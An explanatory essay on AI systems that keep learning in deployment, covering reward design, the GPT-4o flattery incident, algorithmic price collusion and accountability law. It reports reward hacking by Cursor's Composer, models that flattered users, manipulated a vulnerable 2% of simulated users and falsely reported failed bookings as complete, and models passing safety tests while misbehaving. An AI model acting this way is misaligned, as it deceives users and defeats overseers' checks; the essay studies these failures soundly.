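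In their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces.

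Suppose an extra hour of testing is worth $100 to a software company and an extra hour spent making code readable is worth $80. If each hour of testing displaces half an hour of work on readability, the best bonus for testing is $60 an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus falls to $20. If it displaces a full hour and readability is worth $120 an hour, the best bonus is negative, and the company should pay its programmers to test less. If careful testing instead makes readable code easier to write, so that programmers who test more also do more work on readability, the best bonus is above $100. The incentive should be weaker when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

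The extreme case is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and without care the job is worthless. The builder can shift his hours freely between the two, so even a small bonus for punctuality would draw all of them away from care. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee and no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's explicit assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and are willing to divide it as the employer prefers.

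Weak incentives are better when the work the measure omits is essential and competes with the measured work for effort. Strong incentives are safer when the employer can check quality separately or give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Lyft's system divides the work in a similar way, using learning to set the scores and a conventional method to do the matching.

The analogy with employment is looser for a model's willingness to do unrewarded work. Training on a reward gives a model no reason to do such work, but the model starts with habits from earlier training, and lighter training on the reward is likely to leave more of them intact. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) takes the analogy further and argues that gaps in a reward are fundamental and not all due to poor engineering. Human workers fill the gaps in their contracts partly by knowing what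 their community regards as wrong, and an AI system would need a technical way to do the same.

### Failures that Composer's reward left out

Composer's reward is an example of a measure that left out the wrong cases. The engineers discarded attempts with broken tool calls, which kept likely failures out of the reward. On tasks that Composer usually failed, training made ordinary attempts less likely after each failure, but it never made broken calls less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one, broken calls could become more common without ever earning a reward.

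Jackson and colleagues' other example is subtler. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a response with no edits couldn't be penalized for bad code. To simplify, suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it. A risky edit with a 40% chance of survival then has an expected reward of −0.2, while a clarifying question scores 0. Asking is sensible when the instructions are ambiguous, but the reward omitted the user's time, so a needless question wasn't penalized. Composer learned to ask instead of editing, and it made fewer and fewer edits until the engineers changed the reward.

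Revising the reward seems to be routine. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor found that the model had started to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal when it had other tools. The engineers add more rewards when they notice such habits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend roughly this approach, but it works only for habits that someone has noticed.

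More capable models find less obvious gaps in the measure. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer was rewarded for rebuilding it so that tests passed. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Both count as reward hacking because the task was meant to teach Composer to write the feature, though the same methods could help a programmer who had lost the source code. Cursor found both cases with monitoring software.

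### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that supported users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. By April 27 it saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

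OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

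A weighted sum can easily tip over in this way. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.3 higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, flattery pays when

0.3*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*)

which is true for any *w* above 0.4. At a weight of 0.35, training still favours the frank reply, and an engineer might reasonably conclude that the ratings are safe to use. At 0.45, training favours the flattering one.

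Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The managers gave more weight to the good figures than to the testers' vague unease and released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

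The A/B test misled OpenAI because it had the same gap as the reward. The company's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. Training had just pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, so a good result showed that the training had worked but was poor evidence that the replies were good for anybody. OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. The company promised to add such tests, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

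Thumbs-up data may contribute less to sycophancy than people usually assume. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. After the models had learned from examples of good answers, but before any training on people's preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the larger increases came in a later, final stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

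*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a mechanism by which flaws in human feedback lead preference training to favour agreement over correctness. That mechanism could be real and still have had little effect on these three models. Yang and colleagues' models learned from stored pairs of better and worse answers, so their study doesn't test what happens when a company feeds live users' ratings back into a product. Their results still make it less likely that cleaning up the ratings would be enough, because if a model already flatters some users, a feedback loop only has to favour that habit.

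Developers can also cause this damage without a feedback loop, by training for one quality and leaving out another. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user's message stated a belief. A user who rated only how pleasant the conversation was might well prefer the less reliable model.

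### Two users in a hundred

The year before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model would learn from ratings if some users rewarded bad advice (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They simulated the users with other language models and mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, an algorithm made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

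In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by drugs, theft or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify the 2% by their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those hints.

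Encouraging the 2% and giving everyone else sound advice earns the highest ratings in training, because giving everyone the same kind of reply would lose the ratings of one group. This behavior is also hard to detect with averages. If a safe reply scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0, the model's average falls only from 1.00 to 0.98, which many release gates would let through. Williams and colleagues found no difference between this model and the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

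In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The researchers had a second model screen out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lie, but the model learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the safety benchmarks, which might have reassured an operator who relied on them.

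No real people took part in the experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The models were also small even by 2024 standards, though the same behaviour appeared in one with 27 billion parameters. The study therefore shows what models can learn from this kind of reward, but it provides little evidence of how often deployed systems learn it.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with 11 models of different sizes. Half of their simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Whether larger models exploited these users more or less depended on the setting. In the therapy setting they exploited them less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. The correlation was +0.81 when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice on trying something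 harmful for the first time, and +0.72 for political questions.

Their results also show that the harm isn't inevitable. In the therapy setting, larger models earned high rewards by pleasing vulnerable users without encouraging them, perhaps through a better tone or more personal advice. The training method compared several of the model's own replies to the same message, so it could reinforce only behaviour the model already produced fairly often. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this preserves some of a model's earlier safety training. Most of the safety benchmarks they checked didn't predict which models would go wrong. Sycophancy scores were the main exception, and were most useful in the setting with first-time harmful advice.

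### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that it also makes the hacks easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, which alerts developers to each attempted hack.

This argument works well for failures that users notice and mind. Programmers will be annoyed when an assistant asks a fourth unnecessary question, and they will complain when their program crashes. Composer 2.5's detective work also fits, since it arose in artificial tasks with no users to object.

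But an objection helps only if the operator records it. People whose tasks ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed that the work wasn't done, yet the reward never included their cases. The engineers found the needless questions by monitoring the edit rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any complaints. So even where users had good reason to object, the discovery depended on someone at the company checking the right figure.

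Flattery is a harder test of Cursor's argument. OpenAI needed only a weekend of wider use to see that its update had gone wrong, which supports the argument. But users in the A/B test had liked the same model shortly before, and its flattery was unusually crude. A milder version might have stayed in place for months with good ratings.

Users who notice flattery may also drop out of the feedback data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped conversing with chatbots after noticing the flattery and used them only for practical tasks. One user wrote that lonely people begin to accept it. If people who dislike flattery stop chatting while those who want it continue, a flattering chatbot's average rating could rise without anybody changing their mind. This would be a sampling feedback loop of the kind Pagan and colleagues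 describe.

Cursor's argument is weakest when the harm falls on someone other than the user. Cheng and colleagues' ELEPHANT benchmark includes moral disputes told from each side. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that the 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested supported whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. If a landlord and a tenant each ask about the same quarrel, both may be told they are right, and both may give a thumbs-up. Each reply makes the quarrel harder to settle, but neither rating reflects the reply's effect on the other person.

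Whether users' reactions reveal a failure therefore depends on what the measure omits.

| What is missing | Example | Would users' reactions reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dimension | The user's time, when Composer asks needless questions | Usually, if users can perceive it and the operator records their annoyance |
| A time span | The day at the airport when a traveller finds that the chatbot never booked the ticket | Yes, but after the system has collected its reward |
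| A group of people | The other party to a quarrel | No, because they aren't the ones rating the reply |
| A class of cases | Attempts with broken tool calls | Only if the operator stops discarding those cases |

One failure can belong in several rows. GPT-4o's reward gave too little weight to one dimension, frankness, and users also give thumbs-up ratings long before they see the consequences of an impulsive decision. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of health left out a dimension, and it most hurt a group whose care had cost less.

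The obvious remedy for one gap can leave another in place. Asking users more detailed questions may add a missing dimension to the measure, but users can't report a harm that hasn't happened yet. Waiting longer would catch the false booking, but it wouldn't help the tenant whose landlord has been told he is right, because the operator would still be asking only the landlord.

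## Who answers for what the system has learned?

A tenant can't give a thumbs-down to a reply that only his landlord saw. If the reply harms him, the system will learn nothing from the harm unless somebody is accountable to him. A refused loan applicant is in a similar position, because the lender's records will never show whether she would have repaid.

Holding someone accountable for a learned decision requires a known version of the system that made it, a traceable reason for that version's behaviour, a person or body with a duty to answer, and a remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to say who is responsible. Frequent updates also make this harder, even when the system is simple.

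### Versions, signatures and remedies

A company that releases a new version every five hours can release about 430 in three months. Suppose a programmer discovers in June that a coding agent damaged her database in March. The June version may never make that mistake, so failing to reproduce it doesn't show that the March version didn't make it. An agent that keeps adding to a store of notes may have no version number, since its behaviour depends on what the store contained at the time. If the policy makes random draws, as Thompson sampling does, even the right version may act differently when it is run again.

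Frequent updates also change what a responsible person can promise. A manager can examine a model once a year and sign for it. When the model changes several times a day, she can realistically sign only for the procedure that produces and tests each version. That can still be a real commitment, provided she also answers for behaviour the tests failed to cover.

Mistakes also become harder to remedy. A lender can reverse one refusal with a phone call. But if a bad update was in use for a week, the lender also has to find the other people it wrongly refused, perhaps by rerunning that week's refused applications through the previous version. Restoring that version doesn't reverse those refusals, and the week's decisions stay in the lender's records, where they can affect the next update.

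### Tracing behaviour to data

*Data attribution* methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. The imaginary lender refused newly self-employed applicants because 79 of 100 earlier borrowers had repaid, just below its 80% cutoff. Removing one default raises the repayment rate to 79 out of 99, or 79.8%, and the refusals continue. Removing any two raises it to 79 out of 98, or 80.6%, and the refusals stop. By this test, no single default caused the refusals, but each of the 210 possible pairs of defaults did.

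Attribution works better for groups of records. Without the second year's loans, the rate is 45 out of 50, or 90%, so the lender can trace the refusals to that year. An operator can find a mislabelled batch or a faulty data supplier the same way.

Retraining a large model thousands of times costs too much, so researchers use approximations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate that removing example *z* from *n* training examples changes the model's error on case *x* by about

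(1/*n*) · ∇ℓ(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

The two ∇ℓ terms are the directions in which moving the weights would increase the error on each case fastest, and *H* describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current weights. The approximation assumes that training has settled at a point of lowest error. Large neural networks often haven't reached such a point, and a system that updates every few hours may never reach one.

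Even exact attribution would miss a good deal. It can't account for whether people the lender refused would have repaid, because those records don't exist. Removing an early default from the data leaves all the later records in place, although without that default the lender would have made different loans and collected different records. Attribution also takes the operator's choice of measure as given. A list of the thumbs-up ratings that made GPT-4o more flattering would be less useful than knowing who decided to train on thumbs-up ratings.

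### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for something only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers when it works as specified and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
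3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to surroundings that the manufacturer can't predict.
4. Nobody can make up for this by inspection or supervision. People can't read what a neural network has stored, and the machine may act too fast for them or have information they lack.
5. Society won't give up these machines, because fixed programs can't do the same work.

Therefore, people will keep using machines that take some actions nobody controls, and holding anyone responsible for those actions would be unjust.

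Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The third premise is about cases like that of an office lift that learns from the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. She misses a meeting, and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer says that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. A proof that the lift will eventually reach the best average performance doesn't help her, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors on the way.

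Matthias thinks there are already cases where nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, people call it an accident, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

### Replies to the argument

The strongest reply is that operators control what the system is set to optimise and whether it is released, even if they don't control each action. The lift's maker had set it to minimise average waiting time. If one passenger in 1,000 waits for half an hour, the average rises by only 1.8 seconds, so minimising the average does little to prevent such waits. An engineer could have foreseen this without knowing which passenger would be stranded, and could have penalised very long waits. Most victims care mainly about whether the manufacturer is responsible for selling such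 lifts without a proper warning. Matthias concedes in a footnote that it might be, but he treats this as a separate question.

This reply fits many failures of real systems. OpenAI called its release of the flattering GPT-4o a wrong decision, and the people who made that decision had heard their testers' doubts. The reply is weaker the first time a system finds a loophole nobody had thought of, as Composer did with its invalid tool calls. It is also weak against a small firm that rents a model and had no say in its reward. But ignorance becomes a worse excuse with every published failure, and a company that discards failed tool calls today has Composer's case as a warning.

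The fifth premise is open to doubt as well. Society may need machines that have learned, but not machines that keep learning while in use. A lender can freeze its model for a year and examine the next one before release. If it chooses faster updates because they are more profitable, it can hardly claim that it was forced to give up control.

A different reply is that people can have a duty to answer without deserving blame. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but control matters more for blame than for paying compensation or giving an explanation. Employers commonly have to pay for harm their employees do at work, although they can't predict everything an employee will do. A law can likewise decide in advance that whoever profits from a learning machine and can insure against its mistakes must pay for them.

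The European Union's new Product Liability Directive can make manufacturers liable for some harms caused by what their systems learn. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective have to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they do have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, with some help from the court in complicated cases. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a baker whose only harm was being refused a loan.

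A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the EU has withdrawn it. Wilson and colleagues report that citizens' groups had already criticised it for leaving claimants with the burden of proving causation.

Several parties can also share responsibility, but this works only if they agree on their shares beforehand. Otherwise, each can blame the others, and the applicant gets nothing. These replies leave a much smaller gap than the one Matthias described. There may still be harms for which nobody deserves blame, but somebody can nearly always be made to explain them and pay compensation.

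### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Pricing software is a hard test for these replies because the operator's measure is profit, which companies are expected to pursue. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each used a learning algorithm to set its prices. The algorithms received only past prices and their own profits as inputs. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

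In each period, both algorithms chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the level a monopolist would choose. Each algorithm kept a table with an estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for charging price *a* after the previous period's pair of prices *s*. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After earning profit *π* and arriving at a new pair *s*′, the algorithm updated the entry it had just used:

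*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Like Lyft's driver values, this adds the immediate gain to the estimated value of what comes next. The maximum is over the prices *a*′ the algorithm could charge in the next period, and *δ*, usually 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then explored less and less.

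Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 means full competition and 1 means that the firms earn as much as a perfect cartel. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, with 1,000 simulated markets for each, and Δ ranged from about 70% to 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

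High prices alone don't prove collusion, since an algorithm might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. So the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its price too, and both then returned to their old prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the original price cut unprofitable. The algorithm that cut first typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted future profits.

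The algorithms also priced far more competitively when punishment couldn't work. When *δ* was lowered to 0.35, which gave the future much less weight, Δ fell to 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for up to 12 percentage points of that. For algorithms with no memory of past prices, Δ was only slightly higher than rounding would explain.

### How far the result carries

The most obvious objection is that the algorithms learn slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years at one price every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, though, and companies could do some of the training offline. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new opponents, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The simulated market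 was also unusually simple. Both firms used the same kind of algorithm, and Δ fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random.

Critics have questioned whether the algorithms really collude. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, analysed how this type of algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated traders of stored electricity and argued that apparent collusion can come from too little exploration. Calvano and colleagues have a partial answer. In their main experiment, both algorithms ended up with the best possible response to each other in about half of the markets, and in the rest they usually earned only slightly less than the best response would have. The final strategies are therefore unlikely to be simple blunders, but this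 result doesn't settle how the algorithms came to learn them.

Newer systems weaken the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected the size of the gap. Some evidence also comes from a real market, German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from the pattern of price changes, and they couldn't see what the software had learned.

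### What competition law prohibits

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty requires an agreement or a concerted practice. A shop that watches its rival's prices and decides on its own to match them breaks neither rule. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did much the same, so the researchers warn that current policy would not cover this kind of collusion.

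When people agree on prices and use software to carry out the plan, responsibility is easy to assign. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. They had used algorithms to coordinate their prices.

Shared confidential data is a different problem from learned coordination. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, which the software used in its recommendations to all of them. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict both how the software is trained and how it recommends rents. RealPage could not use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old.

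Such cases are harder to win when the software does not pool competitors' data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. On appeal, the plaintiffs did not claim that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

California has gone further with a law that, since January 2026, has expressly covered *common pricing algorithms*, which two or more businesses use and which draw on competitors' data, confidential or not. The law prohibits both using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and pressuring a business to adopt the price it recommends. Two shops that each train their own algorithm, as in the simulations, would still fall outside this definition.

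The lack of a responsible party is not the main difficulty in any of these examples. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee under the firm's direction, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. If two firms' algorithms learned to punish price cuts, each firm would have to answer for its own software, but the law might not prohibit what the software did.

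Calvano and colleagues see pricing algorithms as easier to investigate than human cartels in one respect, because an authority can demand a copy of the algorithm and test it in a simulated market. They could establish exactly how their own algorithms would react to any price, but a real investigator could do this only if the firm had kept the version that set the prices in question.

### EU rules for systems that keep learning

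The EU's AI Act deals directly with feedback loops only in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The category generally excludes ordinary coding assistants and shops' pricing software.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The paragraph on learning, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reprints, requires developers to stop biased outputs from feeding into the system's later inputs, or to make this as unlikely as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A lender whose refusals prevent it from finding out that its estimates were wrong seems to be a clear example of such a loop. The paragraph doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable or require exploration, so two lenders could comply in very different ways.

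High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Six months is too short to see how a one-year loan turns out, but banks must keep these logs under their own financial rules, which may well require longer. The Act's recitals, also on DATUREX's site, give continued learning as a reason for requiring providers to monitor their systems after release, and add that providers should report serious incidents.

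Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess whether it complies with the Act, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider decided on them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documents. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the assessment must have covered them. So a lender could retrain its system every month without a new assessment if it had set out from the start what the retraining may change and within what limits. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved.

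None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a lender's model is already learning in November 2027, two years of retraining may change every weight without any engineer changing the design, which raises the question of whether the model is still exempt. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, June 2026) examines where ordinary evolution ends and substantial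 modification begins.

The amendments left the exception for planned changes alone but added a provision that is useful for detecting loops. The final text on EUR-Lex lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The provision does not require companies to make these checks.

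### Change plans for medical devices

American law has a similar arrangement for medical devices, with an outside reviewer. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. They can then make the planned changes without a new application each time. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes each intended change, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the update, and assesses the benefits and risks. It also states whether updates happen automatically and whether every hospital gets the same update. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

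A plan requires somebody to decide in advance what the system may learn, which partly answers Matthias. How much it protects patients depends on its tests. If the plan for the imaginary cancer centre's model had required only that its AUC not fall, the centre could have stopped treating the patients who benefited most and the model would still have passed.

### The right to contest a single decision

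Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision, and can contest it.

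Wilson and colleagues point out that these protections depend on the word "solely", so a company might escape them by adding a person who approves whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this loophole. In 2023 it ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company will find it hard to give that explanation if it can't tell which version of its model scored an applicant.

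| Rule | Applies to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A single decision | Human review on request, and a chance to contest the decision |
| AI Act, logging | Each use of the system | Record events and keep the logs |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The learning | Reduce the risk of biased feedback loops |
| AI Act, Article 43 | The learning | Fix changes in advance or assess the system again |
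| FDA change plans | The learning | Keep to the authorised changes and tests |

The duties in the table are poorly connected. If the baker successfully contests her refusal under the GDPR, Article 22 doesn't require the lender to add that ruling to the historic record or to look for similar cases. The engineers responsible for the learning can meet their own duties without hearing about her case.

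## Which checks make such a loop accountable, and what do they cost?

The engineers who run the learning would hear about the baker's case if the lender had a routine for passing rulings back to them. Such routines cost money and slow the learning. How much an operator needs them depends on how freely it lets the system learn. Researchers disagree about whether a system in use should keep learning at all.

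### The case for never stopping

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue that a deployed system should never stop learning if it still receives a reward and its surroundings are too complex for it to find a perfect policy. A program that plays checkers perfectly can stop, because more learning wouldn't win it more games. A lender's model should keep learning because its own decisions change who applies, the economy and the lender's goals change, and some applicants resemble nobody in the records. A fixed model gets worse until someone notices and retrains it, then starts getting worse again. Waiting for people to trigger each update wastes whatever the system could have gained in between. In the researchers' simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, but one that kept learning coped.

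Behdin and colleagues argue that even a thoroughly tested fixed policy will face conditions that change after the tests, so it either degrades or needs someone to step in, and both carry risks. They still want operators to monitor a learning system continually and keep a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves.

Their argument applies only where the reward "exists and can be trusted", and its weakest part is that they count click-through rates, revenue and accept rates as reliable feedback. Operators can measure these figures accurately, but OpenAI could also count its thumbs-up ratings accurately, and training on them still seems to have made GPT-4o flatter users more. If a measure leaves out something important, a system that never stops learning has more time to exploit the omission.

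### The case for fixed, tested versions

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the opposite case, a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, the assistant learns from its users. Some of them object to refusals, usually for legitimate reasons, so it learns to refuse less often. Nobody has attacked it, but the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use. Testing it more often may not help, because it could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

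This thought experiment concerns a model that changes with every conversation. Cursor's loop produces distinct versions that somebody can test, so the disagreement about such systems is mostly over how much testing fits between releases. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that a system with well-defined tasks can take a full set of tests after every learning step, but a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user has too many tasks and copies for that. A credit model has one task, so its operator has little excuse for skipping the tests.

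Gazi and colleagues describe a compromise in which an algorithm learns on its own during a deployment, then people analyse the data and revise the algorithm before the next one. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports on two clinical trials of algorithms that learned in use. In the first, Oralytics, an algorithm updated weekly and decided twice a day whether to send each of 79 people a message about brushing their teeth. In the second, MiWaves, an algorithm updated daily and decided twice a day whether to message each of 122 young adults in a programme to reduce cannabis use. The researchers had fixed the reward and the two possible actions, sending a message or not, beforehand, so the algorithms could learn only when a message helped.

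### Ruling on a random sample

An operator that can't afford to review every decision can draw some at random and have a person rule on each. Suppose a credit officer reviews 300 of the lender's decisions and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^300

At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 cases is 4.9%. If the officer finds none, the lender can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. More generally, *n* cases without a mistake put the upper limit at about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases. If the officer finds three mistakes in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

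The limit applies to the average over all decisions. Suppose beekeepers make up 0.5% of applicants and the lender wrongly refuses every one of them. The overall error rate is then only 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that the sample contains no beekeepers. To get the same 1% limit for beekeepers, the officer would have to review about 300 of them. The lender can draw extra cases from small groups, but only if somebody has thought of those groups.

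Adjudication is the most direct check on an incomplete measure. If the loan officer phones some borrowers, she may find the borrower who sold her van to repay a loan that the lender recorded as a success. She may also find careless approvals that happened to turn out well. But she can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

The sample has to include cases that nobody has complained about or flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in an American food-aid programme. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary reviews raised that number to 27, because these reviews could find kinds of error that the AI never flags.

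One person ruling on 300 cases, at an hour each, would need nearly eight working weeks. Cursor could release about 250 versions in that time, so the result would be an average over versions that users no longer have.

### How well people catch errors

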